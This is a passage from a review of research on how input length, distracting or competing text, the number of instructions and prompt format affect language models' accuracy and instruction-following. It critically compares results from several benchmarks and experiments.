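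The first filler was a collection of essays by the programmer Paul Graham. To check that the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in a separate run to recite it word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, yet its accuracy on those questions was 24.2 points lower than without filler. On the addition task, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

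The researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces because essays might distract a model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 spaces. When the spaces came before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question, the losses reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The distance between evidence and question therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

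The last version masked the filler. A language model weights each earlier token through a calculation called attention, and masking a token blocks attention to it. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but these were still up to 30,000 positions apart because the masked tokens kept their positions.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Points lost with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Points lost with 30,000 masked tokens |
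|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Commercial models were mostly steadier, though Du and colleagues could test them only with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task and between 1 and 7 points on the others, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The exception was a Claude model, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no answer that the scoring method could extract. At every length, the Claude score for addition is also identical to the one for programming, which looks like a copying error.

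Du and colleagues propose shortening the input. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a small part of the gain comes from something other than shortening. For GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark of long inputs, the gain was at most 4 points. The method depends on the model finding the right evidence, which is harder in a real document than in these tests.

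### Finding one fact among rivals

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the damage from longer inputs comes from what the added text contains. In the task, the model must copy a number from a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", which appears at a random depth in the input. The input ends by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the input length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was statements in the same form, with the noun drawn at random from a list of 51. In a masked version, neutral filler was hidden from attention, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

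Liu compared the probability the model assigned to the right code with and without filler in the input. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the longest input length in the study.

| Filler | Median loss, ln(probability without filler / probability with it) | Share of the original probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral numbers, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
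| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with neutral filler but fell to between 11% and 21% with competing statements, at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models also kept nearly all their accuracy with neutral filler, though Liu tested them only up to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy for the fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

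Liu explains the difference by the way attention works. The model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

```
share of the evidence = e^(its score) / (e^(its score) + sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)
```

How much irrelevant text draws attention away from the evidence depends on how low the model scores that text and how much of it there is. Suppose the evidence is a single token and 1,000 irrelevant tokens each score 10 points lower. Together they receive only 0.045 times as much attention as the evidence, so the evidence keeps 96% of the total. Just two irrelevant tokens that score as high as the evidence would cut its share to a third. At the lower score, it would take 32,000 tokens to cut the share to about 41%.

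Across 126,473 trials on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Length varied only fourfold in this analysis, which limits how much of the variance it could explain. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the result is a correlation.

A more serious problem is that many of the competing inputs have no right answer. With nouns drawn from a list of 51, some statements give a different code for the river itself. An input of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these on average, and nothing marked one code as the true one. A perfect reader would have to guess, and would give the code that Liu counted as correct a probability of about 2%. The model gave it about 1%. Most of that loss therefore reflects a contradictory text and not a failure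 to read it. (The reported accuracy of 11% to 21% is higher than guessing would produce, which the paper does not explain.)

Some of the shorter inputs happened to contain no second code for the same noun, which allows a fairer comparison. Accuracy was 97% to 100% on these inputs, compared with 25% to 52% on inputs with at least one contradiction. So statements that merely resembled the evidence did little harm up to 2,048 tokens. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the study cannot show whether resemblance alone becomes harmful at those lengths.

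### How far the two studies disagree

Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, but interprets them differently. The model cannot read masked text, so adding more of it only increases the distance between the evidence and the question. In the copying task, masking the filler did much more harm than leaving it visible. Liu attributes this to long gaps in position that do not occur in training, and concludes that masking is a poor test of length.

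Blank spaces are also a poor test of the effect of length. In a smaller experiment on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked, and 36.0% with spaces. A long run of spaces seems to lower accuracy by itself, perhaps because it is unusual input.

Liu describes the masking result as the only remaining evidence that length alone does harm, but adding essays to the prompt also halved Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K. The essays were ordinary, visible text unrelated to the problems. They may have distracted the model, but they contained no competing answer.

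The tasks differ enough to explain most of the conflict. Liu's models had to find a number and copy it, while Du and colleagues' models had to find facts and then use them to work something out. Du and colleagues' models could recite the facts from a long input far better than they could use them, so in both studies models could still find a fact among a good deal of irrelevant text. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning, and tested neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. Both studies used mainly small models, and those in Liu's copying task had at most 3 billion parameters.

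*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested larger and newer models on shortened inputs. One of the benchmarks, BABILong, scatters simple facts about people and objects through the text of old books. Arjmandi cut the inputs to a quarter of their length while keeping every fact. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 27.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5% to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (72.5% to 73.3%) and GPT-5.5 (93.3% to 95.0%). Arjmandi says the two stronger models were already at their ceiling, which is true of GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.7 still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and irrelevant text was probably not the reason.

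Shortening an input to test the effect of length can also remove information the model needs. When Arjmandi cut out the middle of each input in the same study, GPT-5.5 fell from 92.1% to 30.8%, because the cut usually removed necessary facts. Scores could also fall when the relevant text stayed in. On MRCR, where a model must reproduce one earlier reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after the irrelevant turns were removed.

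Competing text can also lower performance when it contradicts nothing. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept inputs at a fixed length and replaced filler with passages that were on the topic of the question but did not contain the answer. The first few passages caused most of the loss in performance. In one test with 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B suffered 58% of its total loss when a tenth of the filler had been replaced. The attention formula predicts this pattern because a few high-scoring passages soon make up most of the sum, leaving little attention for later ones to draw away. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) likewise found that models recovered more answers when weaker competing passages replaced strong ones at nearly the same length.

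Liu advises removing conflicting statements rather than shortening the input, but Gao and colleagues found that filtering out passages helped mainly because it made the input shorter. Removing misleading passages made a large difference only when almost none were left, so a developer who can remove only some of them may gain more from reducing the total length.

### Longer inputs and harder tasks

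In practical work, long inputs often come with hard tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this in *ProgramDistill* with nine coding agents, models that read and edit software over many steps. Each agent received a web application with missing features and had to restore them by studying a working copy. The paper uses "depth" for the number of features that depended on one another, which ranged from one to eight. An attempt counted as a success only if the whole sequence worked. From depth 1 to depth 8, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens per step, and the mean success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%.

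To see whether the longer prompts were to blame, Kim and colleagues grouped the attempts by prompt size:

| Mean prompt size per step | Success at depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success fell with depth in every group, so prompt length cannot account for the whole decline. Some decline is inevitable when every feature has to work. If an agent had an independent 96% chance of restoring each feature, it would restore all eight 72% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of the single-feature tasks but only 32% of those at depth 8.

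The table also shows lower success with longer prompts at depths 1 and 4. This is weak evidence that length itself matters, because nobody assigned the prompt sizes. An agent that gets stuck takes more steps, which lengthens its prompt, so long prompts can result from failure as well as cause it. The groups may also contain different mixes of models. When Kim and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, longer prompts went with slightly higher scores (a correlation of 0.11).

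### Whether an instruction keeps its hold

These results all concern finding facts and solving problems. Measuring steerability instead requires keeping one instruction the same while the text around it grows.

In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with word counts. They cut long texts to under 1,000 words or to between 1,000 and 5,000, or left them above 5,000, and asked 26 models to continue each one at a given length. Their score measures steering error on one attribute. An answer of exactly the right length gets 100, an answer 20% too long gets 67, and an answer 20% too short gets 37. For 21 of the 26 models, the score fell markedly as the input grew, by up to 13.6 points. This is fairly direct evidence that longer input weakens control, though the text itself changed along with its length, and models may tend to write longer continuations of longer texts.

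McMillan found no such effect in a more realistic setting. Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions at the start of a session. McMillan put a rule in this file to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", and varied the amount of other material from 25 to 500 lines. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the rule in 60.0% of functions with 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. Moving the rule to five different places in a 250-line file changed compliance by at most 5.9 points, which could be chance, and compliance did not dip when the rule was in the middle. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment.

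A 500-line file is probably only several thousand tokens, so this result provides little evidence about very long inputs. It does suggest that the position effect found in question answering need not apply to a standing rule. An instruction's position can still matter in other ways. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed identical instructions in different parts of the prompt, and compliance ranged from 26% when they were in a tool description to 65% when they were repeated.

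McMillan did find that, within a session, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. The decline was steep when the agent built a dashboard, but there was no steady trend when it built a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, and it does not isolate the effect of distance from the rule, because the input also grows as a session goes on, and any functions without the comment become examples that the agent may copy.

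In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) found no decline. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model kept to 12 facts and rules through 142 and 200 turns, each with hundreds of words of irrelevant text. GPT-4o often restated the facts in its summaries, so the context usually contained a recent copy, which may explain the result.

### Whether a prompt can be too short

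*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) tested short prompts. Nine models had to explain concepts such as photosynthesis and recursion in exactly 35 words. Baxi used GPT-5.1 to compress prompts of about 135 words to roughly 69, 27, 13 and 2 words. Three judge models then scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 10. The average was 8.12 for the two-word prompts, 6.54 for the 27-word prompts and 8.03 for the full prompts. Baxi concludes that compliance is worst with medium-length prompts and that very short ones do not weaken it.

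The high score for two-word prompts is hard to interpret, because two words can hardly name a concept and also ask for exactly 35 words. Baxi suggests that models answer such prompts briefly by default. If so, their answers would be near the limit by chance, and the score would not be evidence that the models can control length.

The scores for the 27-word prompts are also inconsistent. The text reports an average of 6.54 out of 10, but a table of results by model gives scores between 0.08 and 0.29 out of 1. The list of models also changes between sections. The study relied on the judges to count the words, although a program could have done it. The paper calls one 24-word answer nearly perfect, but under its scoring rules that answer should earn 4 or 5 out of 10.

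In a follow-up, Baxi kept the 27-word prompts but removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged comprehensive, detailed and helpful answers. Compliance rose to between 0.95 and 1.00 for every model. The request for detail had conflicted with the word limit, and if the scores are roughly right, this conflict reduced compliance more than the length of the prompt did. Baxi takes the result as proof that training models to be helpful causes the violations, but the experiment did not change the training.

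Small differences in length can still matter when they change how an instruction reads. The longer sentence that Zhan and colleagues tried lowered compliance by more than any difference McMillan found when moving a rule within a 250-line file. The studies used different models and instructions, but a developer with a short prompt probably gains more by stating the constraint plainly than by adding or removing words elsewhere.

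## Many instructions and long conversations

Long prompts often contain many instructions, and each one is another chance for the answer to fail. Suppose a model follows any single instruction 98% of the time, and breaking one makes it no more or less likely to break another. The perfect-response rate is then a simple product:

```
perfect-response rate with n instructions = 0.98^n

n = 10    82%
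n = 32    52%
n = 80    20%
```

The summary request with thirty extra rules had 32 constraints, so a model this reliable would satisfy all of them only about half the time. The product rule assumes that failures are independent and that the model follows each instruction as often when it is given with many others as when it is given alone.

### Testing the product rule

Harada and colleagues tested both assumptions with 216 writing tasks from IFEval. They kept each task the same while increasing the number of instructions from one to ten. They drew the instructions from 15 verifiable types and chose ones that never contradicted each other. The two predictions in the table are the average rates in the first two columns, each raised to the tenth power.

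| Model | Followed when alone | Followed among ten | Predicted from the rate alone | Predicted from the rate among ten | Actual perfect-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

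The second assumption fails. GPT-4o followed each instruction 94% of the time when it was given alone and 85% of the time when it was one of ten, which lowers the expected rate of perfect responses to ten instructions from 54% to 20%. The independence assumption holds fairly well. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison using a separate rate for each type of instruction. Across six models, predictions based on rates measured alone missed the actual perfect-response rate at ten instructions by 34 points on average, while predictions based on rates measured among ten missed it by 2.

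The second method requires testing the model with ten instructions first, so it is hardly a forecast. A logistic regression that used only the number of instructions did just as well with about 500 test prompts, with an average error of 2 points on combinations not used to fit it. But it also needed data from prompts with close to the number of instructions being predicted. When the researchers fitted it to prompts with at most nine instructions, its prediction for ten was off by 3 points. When they fitted it to prompts with at most five, the prediction was off by 15 points.

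A model's score on prompts with few instructions is a poor guide to its score on prompts with many. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are within 2 points of each other on the original IFEval, where prompts contain at most three instructions, yet Qwen2.5-72B almost never satisfied ten instructions at once. Reasoning helped, with o3-mini's success rate at ten instructions rising from 53% at its lowest reasoning setting to 78% at its highest.

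The number of instructions can also be a misleading explanation for a model's failures. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for short programs that followed up to six style rules. With all six, GPT-4o succeeded 68% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1%. Claude kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in 2% when the other five were present. One of those five required a licence notice, which would break the limit every time if the model pasted it in long lines.

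That explanation is a guess, but it fits the results. If one pair of rules always clashed and the rules were drawn at random, the pair would be absent from 93%, 80%, 60%, 33% and 0% of prompts with two, three, four, five and six rules. Claude's perfect-response rates were 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%. A developer with a prompt that contains such a clash would gain far more from finding it than from shortening the list.

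### Up to 500 keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested far more instructions. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes every word on a list, such as "accountability", in its exact form. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten, and a program checks which words appear. They ran 20 models from seven providers, five times at each step.

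At 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them. The next two were OpenAI's o3 at 62.8% and Grok 3 at 61.9%. Newer models were not always better: Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 52.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 44.6%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords, then declined more steeply and became less consistent between runs.
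- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell quickly, then levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

These figures are the share of individual instructions followed, which is much higher than the share of responses that follow every instruction. A model that included each of 150 keywords 99% of the time would be "nearly perfect" by this measure, but under the product rule it would include all 150 in only 22% of its reports. Kutomanov recounts that in Eliav's experiment, which also varied the format of the rules, nearly every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule once there were 80 of them.

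A keyword's position mattered most in lists of intermediate length. With few keywords, errors were about as common at the end of the list as at the start. With around 150 to 200, the last third of the list had noticeably more errors than the first. Beyond 300, the difference shrank because the models were omitting keywords throughout the list. Putting the important instructions first may therefore help a developer with 150 rules more than one with 15 or 500.

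The models mostly failed by leaving keywords out. At 500 keywords, Llama 4 Scout omitted a keyword about 35 times as often as it wrote a variant such as "accountable". Short answers may explain some of the omissions. With 500 keywords to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, and a judge model rated its reports as less coherent.

All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models would probably do better. The task is also narrow. An instruction to include a word is among the easiest to follow, and the test has no rules about tone or rules that apply only under certain conditions.

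### Isolating the load

In both studies, a falling score might reflect a harder writing task rather than a limit on how many instructions the model can apply. Fitting 500 business terms into one coherent report is harder than fitting in 50, even for a writer with a perfect memory. IFScale rejected plain lists of words and incoherent reports and made the model try again, so the terms had to fit together.

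Kutomanov chose an artificial task to avoid this problem. The model receives a text made of short English nouns in random order, ten to a line, and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone". It must copy the text and apply every rule, for example by replacing each "lake" with "stone". Each rule affects only its own word, and no replacement triggers another rule, so following one rule never makes another harder to satisfy. A program can determine the right word at every position.

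The study tested GPT-4o mini on 2,958 prompts, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. The model had to replace 642,430 words in total. Kutomanov fitted an equation for the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct replacement. On this scale, 0 means a 50% chance and 2.94 means 95%.

```
ln(odds of a right replacement)
  = 18.8
  − loss from text length and position in the answer
  − 12.07 × (1 − e^(−p/0.67))     p = share of the text's distinct words that have a rule
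  − 0.43 × log2(m)                m = number of rules
  − 0.041 × (r^0.74 − 1)          r = place of this rule in the list
  ± difficulty of the particular prompt
```

Doubling the number of rules lowers the log odds by 0.43, whether the list grows from 2 to 4 or from 64 to 128. A rule's place in the list has almost no effect in the first eight places, but places 65 to 128 lower the log odds by about 1. Unlike in some studies of long documents, performance did not recover at the end of the list, although the last rules were closest to the text.

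How often the rules apply matters much more. If every word in the text needs replacing, the loss is about 9.4. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly when the text had only eight distinct words, and nearly all of them when it had 64, even though that text was longer. The study did not test whether the same holds for ordinary prompts. If it does, a rule about every sentence would be harder for a model to follow than several rules that rarely apply.

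At the start of the answer, text length had little effect until the text reached about 270 words. Beyond that, each doubling of the length caused a drop of 1.6. Far enough into an answer, each doubling of the position caused a drop of about 2.7, regardless of text length.

In 995 of the 2,958 prompts, the model also skipped or merged lines or stopped early. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of these errors by about 11. The number of rules made no difference at a given length and share of replaced words. Many of the failures in this experiment therefore come from copying a long text and have little to do with the number of rules.

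### What the capacity figure means

Kutomanov's main result is an "instruction capacity" of about 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct replacements, or 18 to 19 if every word must be replaced. The calculation does not show that GPT-4o mini gets 95% of replacements right when it has 38 rules.

The log odds start at 18.8, and the model stays above 95% overall until they fall to about 5, a drop of 13.8. (The threshold is higher than 2.94, the log odds of 95%, because some prompts are harder than others.) For each added rule, Kutomanov subtracts one penalty for making the list longer and another for the rule's place in the list, and the total reaches 13.8 at the 37th or 38th rule. But the penalty for a rule's place affects only the replacements made under that rule, so adding up the penalties for all 38 places does not give the odds for any actual replacement.

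Putting 38 rules directly into the equation, however, gives log odds of about 16 for the last rule in the list, which is close to certainty. This result is for a short text with rare replacements, the conditions for which Kutomanov defines the capacity. Kutomanov acknowledges that the capacity figure is not the point at which an individual replacement falls to 95%. The conditions are also impossible to meet exactly, because a text in which 38 replaced words are rare has to be long. The capacity may still be useful for comparing models, but it is not a safe number of rules for a prompt.

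The separate effects are more informative than the total, though they come from one small model, GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. Kutomanov warns that larger or newer models may follow different laws. The measurement would have cost about $6 at list prices. Kutomanov estimates that the same procedure would cost about $9,500 for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, because they cost far more per token and can write much longer answers. Results from one model are enough to show that the effects of the number of rules, their order and their frequency can be measured separately, but not how much each matters for the models people use now.

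### Instructions in realistic prompts

Kutomanov reviews two benchmarks that are closer to ordinary use. One of them, AgentIF, uses long instructions from real agent applications, each combining a system prompt with a user request. The instructions contain 11.9 constraints on average, including conditions and rules for using tools. The best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. Under the product rule, that corresponds to following each constraint about 90% of the time, so a model can score this low without being bad at any one constraint.

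AdvancedIF uses 1,645 conversations written by experts, each with up to 20 criteria. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 with reasoning passed 77.9% on average across complex single requests, requirements carried over several turns, and requirements in a system prompt. A judge model scored the answers, and it agreed only moderately with expert labels (an F1 score of 0.723, where 1 is perfect). The gap between 30% and 77.9% can't be used to measure progress because the two benchmarks differ too much in their prompts and scoring. Both figures come from 2025 papers, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

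A model can also skip parts of a much shorter list of instructions. Ma and Liu, whose test of long conversations found no decline, also gave GPT-4o three requests with several parts or a set length. It left out two of the five topics requested in an explanation of quantum mechanics, listed only five of eight requested items, and wrote 326 words of a 1,000-word essay. With a system prompt asking for as much detail as possible, the essay grew to 988 words, but the list became slightly shorter. Three requests are too few to estimate how often such omissions happen.

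### Following an instruction while doing something else

Other tasks in the prompt can also interfere with following an instruction. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added unrelated tasks to 90 IFEval prompts, each with a verifiable instruction, after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". A program checked whether each response still followed the original instruction.

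| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Every added task lowered compliance by 1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, so harder tasks did not always reduce compliance more. A reworded prompt with a reminder at the end brought compliance to at least 90%.

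The type of instruction made a large difference. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance fell by 50 points when the answer had to end with a given phrase, and Llama's fell by 50 when the answer had to be in JSON. Compliance barely fell when the instruction banned commas or particular words. Mittal compares this to human memory: a ban applies to every word, while an instruction about the ending can be followed only after the model has written everything else.

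Some of these failures may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt. Suppose a user asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase, and then for the answer to an arithmetic problem. A careful person might end the essay with the phrase and solve the problem below it, but a program that checks for the phrase at the end of the whole response would count this as a failure. The same ambiguity affects JSON and bullet counts, but not a ban on commas, so it could produce much of the pattern that Mittal attributes to forgetting. Each instruction type also had only six prompts.

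Mittal also reports interference in the other direction, including the fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 27% that Kutomanov cites. That comparison adds a formatting instruction but also raises the number of problems from one to three. For a single problem, adding the instruction lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. Accuracy with five problems was 53.7%, twice as high as with three, so the 27% is probably not a reliable measure of how much formatting disrupts arithmetic.

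### Instructions over a conversation

In a conversation, users add instructions over time and expect the model to keep following the earlier ones. Kutomanov describes two tests from 2024 in which compliance fell as instructions accumulated. In MMMT-IF, a model answers questions about images over up to 20 turns, and users gradually add up to six rules about the form of its answers. The share of rules followed, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Multi-IF, which covers eight languages, adds one instruction at the second turn and another at the third. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third.

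Neither trend shows the effect of conversation length alone, because the instruction load grew along with the number of turns. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) separated the two by holding the load constant in some conversations and changing it in others. Simulated users with different jobs and interests each asked a model 50 everyday questions in a row. The constraints came from real conversations and covered style, language, layout and numerical limits. A judge model checked every answer against all the constraints in force at that turn. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

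| How the constraints arrive | Average fall, 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | about 11% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls by more than 11% with a single constraint. This appears to be the best model's figure, so it understates the typical decline. Ten of the 11 models have open weights, and several are small.

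The 63% fall also needs careful interpretation because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. It is fairer to compare conversations that have three constraints in force at the same turn. Whether the third constraint arrived at turn 11 or turn 21, average accuracy at that turn dropped below that of conversations that had started with all three. Models therefore seem to handle three constraints better when they receive them together.

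### Why compliance falls with age

Canaverde and colleagues also ran conversations in which a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41, so the length of the conversation cannot by itself explain the decline. The decline seems to depend on how long ago the user gave the instruction. But accuracy fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn, so the earlier conversation did have some effect.

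A model may follow an instruction less reliably because the instruction is further back in the conversation, or because each answer that breaks it becomes an example for the next. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction was no longer in the input, since the researchers dropped the oldest turns when a conversation exceeded a model's context window. This cannot explain the decline in the conversations with random changes, where the user had given every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

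The judge may also have introduced errors. In a check on single answers, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of those that satisfied their constraint. Kutomanov points out that this is as large as the best model's decline over 50 turns. But a constant error rate would lower the scores at every turn and could not make them fall over time. The judge also assessed each answer separately, so its errors are less likely to have grown with the conversation. The errors matter more when comparing one constraint with three, because each extra constraint is another chance for a wrong rejection.

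These results seem to conflict with Ma and Liu's finding of no decline, but the tasks were quite different. GPT-4o's summaries often restated the facts it had to keep, whereas the simulated users in SEQUOR asked everyday questions that a model could answer without mentioning its formatting rules. Harada and colleagues also gave instructions one turn at a time and found a decline as the instructions accumulated.

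### System prompts and personas

Developers usually put lasting instructions in the system prompt, including any persona the model should adopt. SEQUOR does not test this directly, because its constraints appear in user turns and its personas describe the simulated users. Some constraints resemble parts of a persona, such as "All responses must be snarky", but the results combine them with rules about length and layout.

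Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *@skills* that models follow the system message measurably less over successive turns, citing three earlier works. They do not measure the decline themselves, and they use the claim to argue for loading instructions only when an agent needs them, which is what their own product does. More direct evidence about a standing instruction comes from McMillan's coding agent, which became less likely to add its required comment as a session went on, though not in every task.

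A persona could fade at a different rate from a rule about comments or commas. It shapes most sentences of an answer, like Mittal's bans, which held up well alongside other work. But the model also has to apply it constantly, and in Kutomanov's experiment the rules that applied to every word were the hardest to follow. Fading would also be harder to measure for a persona, because no program can check whether an answer is still in character. A judge model would have to decide, and its errors could hide a slow drift or create the appearance of one.

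## Format and length varied together

A layout that makes no difference in a short prompt may matter in a long one. Most experiments cannot detect this, because they compare layouts at one length or vary the length in one layout. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav varied both, using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. One experiment lengthened a list of rules, and the other a reference document. Each experiment presented the same content as markdown, plain text, prose and a table.

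### Up to 160 rules in four formats

In the first experiment, the models had to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Every list included the same five rules, which set the number of paragraphs, a range for the word count, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the perfect-response rate over all formats, based on 160 essays for each model and number of rules.

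| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no essay followed them all. Eliav emphasises that the perfect-response rate collapses by 80 rules in every format. This is weak evidence about format because, by the product rule, even a model that kept each rule 95% of the time would keep all 80 in only 1.7% of its responses. If a bad layout doubled its errors, that rate would fall to 0.02%, and 20 trials per condition would almost never reveal the difference.

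The drop in perfect essays is more informative about the effect of instruction load. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 23.8% of its essays when given 40 rules, but in none of its 160 essays when given 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably in the longer list, about nine of the 160 essays (6%) would have been perfect. This fits Harada and colleagues' finding that models follow an instruction less often when it comes with many others.

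The share of individual rules followed is a better measure for comparing formats. For Sonnet 5, Haiku and Qwen 27B, markdown and plain text were never more than 2.3 points apart. For Qwen 35B, markdown went from 0.3 points ahead of plain text with 10 rules to 4.8 points behind with 160. This is the experiment's clearest sign of a format effect that grows with length, but it is based on only 40 essays per format, and two essays that broke every rule would be enough to create a 5-point gap.

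Gemini Flash had much larger losses with the other two formats. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text. With 80 rules, the share was 10.7 points lower in prose and 15.0 points lower in a table. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text scores. Eliav read Gemini's failed responses and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. Gemini may therefore have processed the rules correctly in every format but sometimes failed to output the essay. The figures probably understate the harm to users, because a response with no essay still counts as following every rule that bans a word.

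### System prompt or user turn

Half of the prompts had the rules in the system prompt, and the other half had them at the start of the user turn, with the system prompt left empty. The table compares how moving the rules and changing their format affected the share of the 160 rules kept, in percentage points.

| Model | Moving the rules to the user turn | Changing plain text to markdown |
|---|---|---|
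| Claude Haiku | +6.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 | −4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference | +1.2 |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Gemini Flash | −8.7 | −0.8 |

Eliav concludes that placement has a larger effect than format in four of the five models. For Qwen 35B, however, the two effects are almost equal, and the comparison leaves out prose and tables, which lowered Gemini's scores more than placement did. The smallest placement effect, 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, may also be chance. Eliav treats it as a real difference, which makes sense only if the 12,800 rule checks for each placement are independent. They come from 80 essays, and one bad essay can break dozens of rules.

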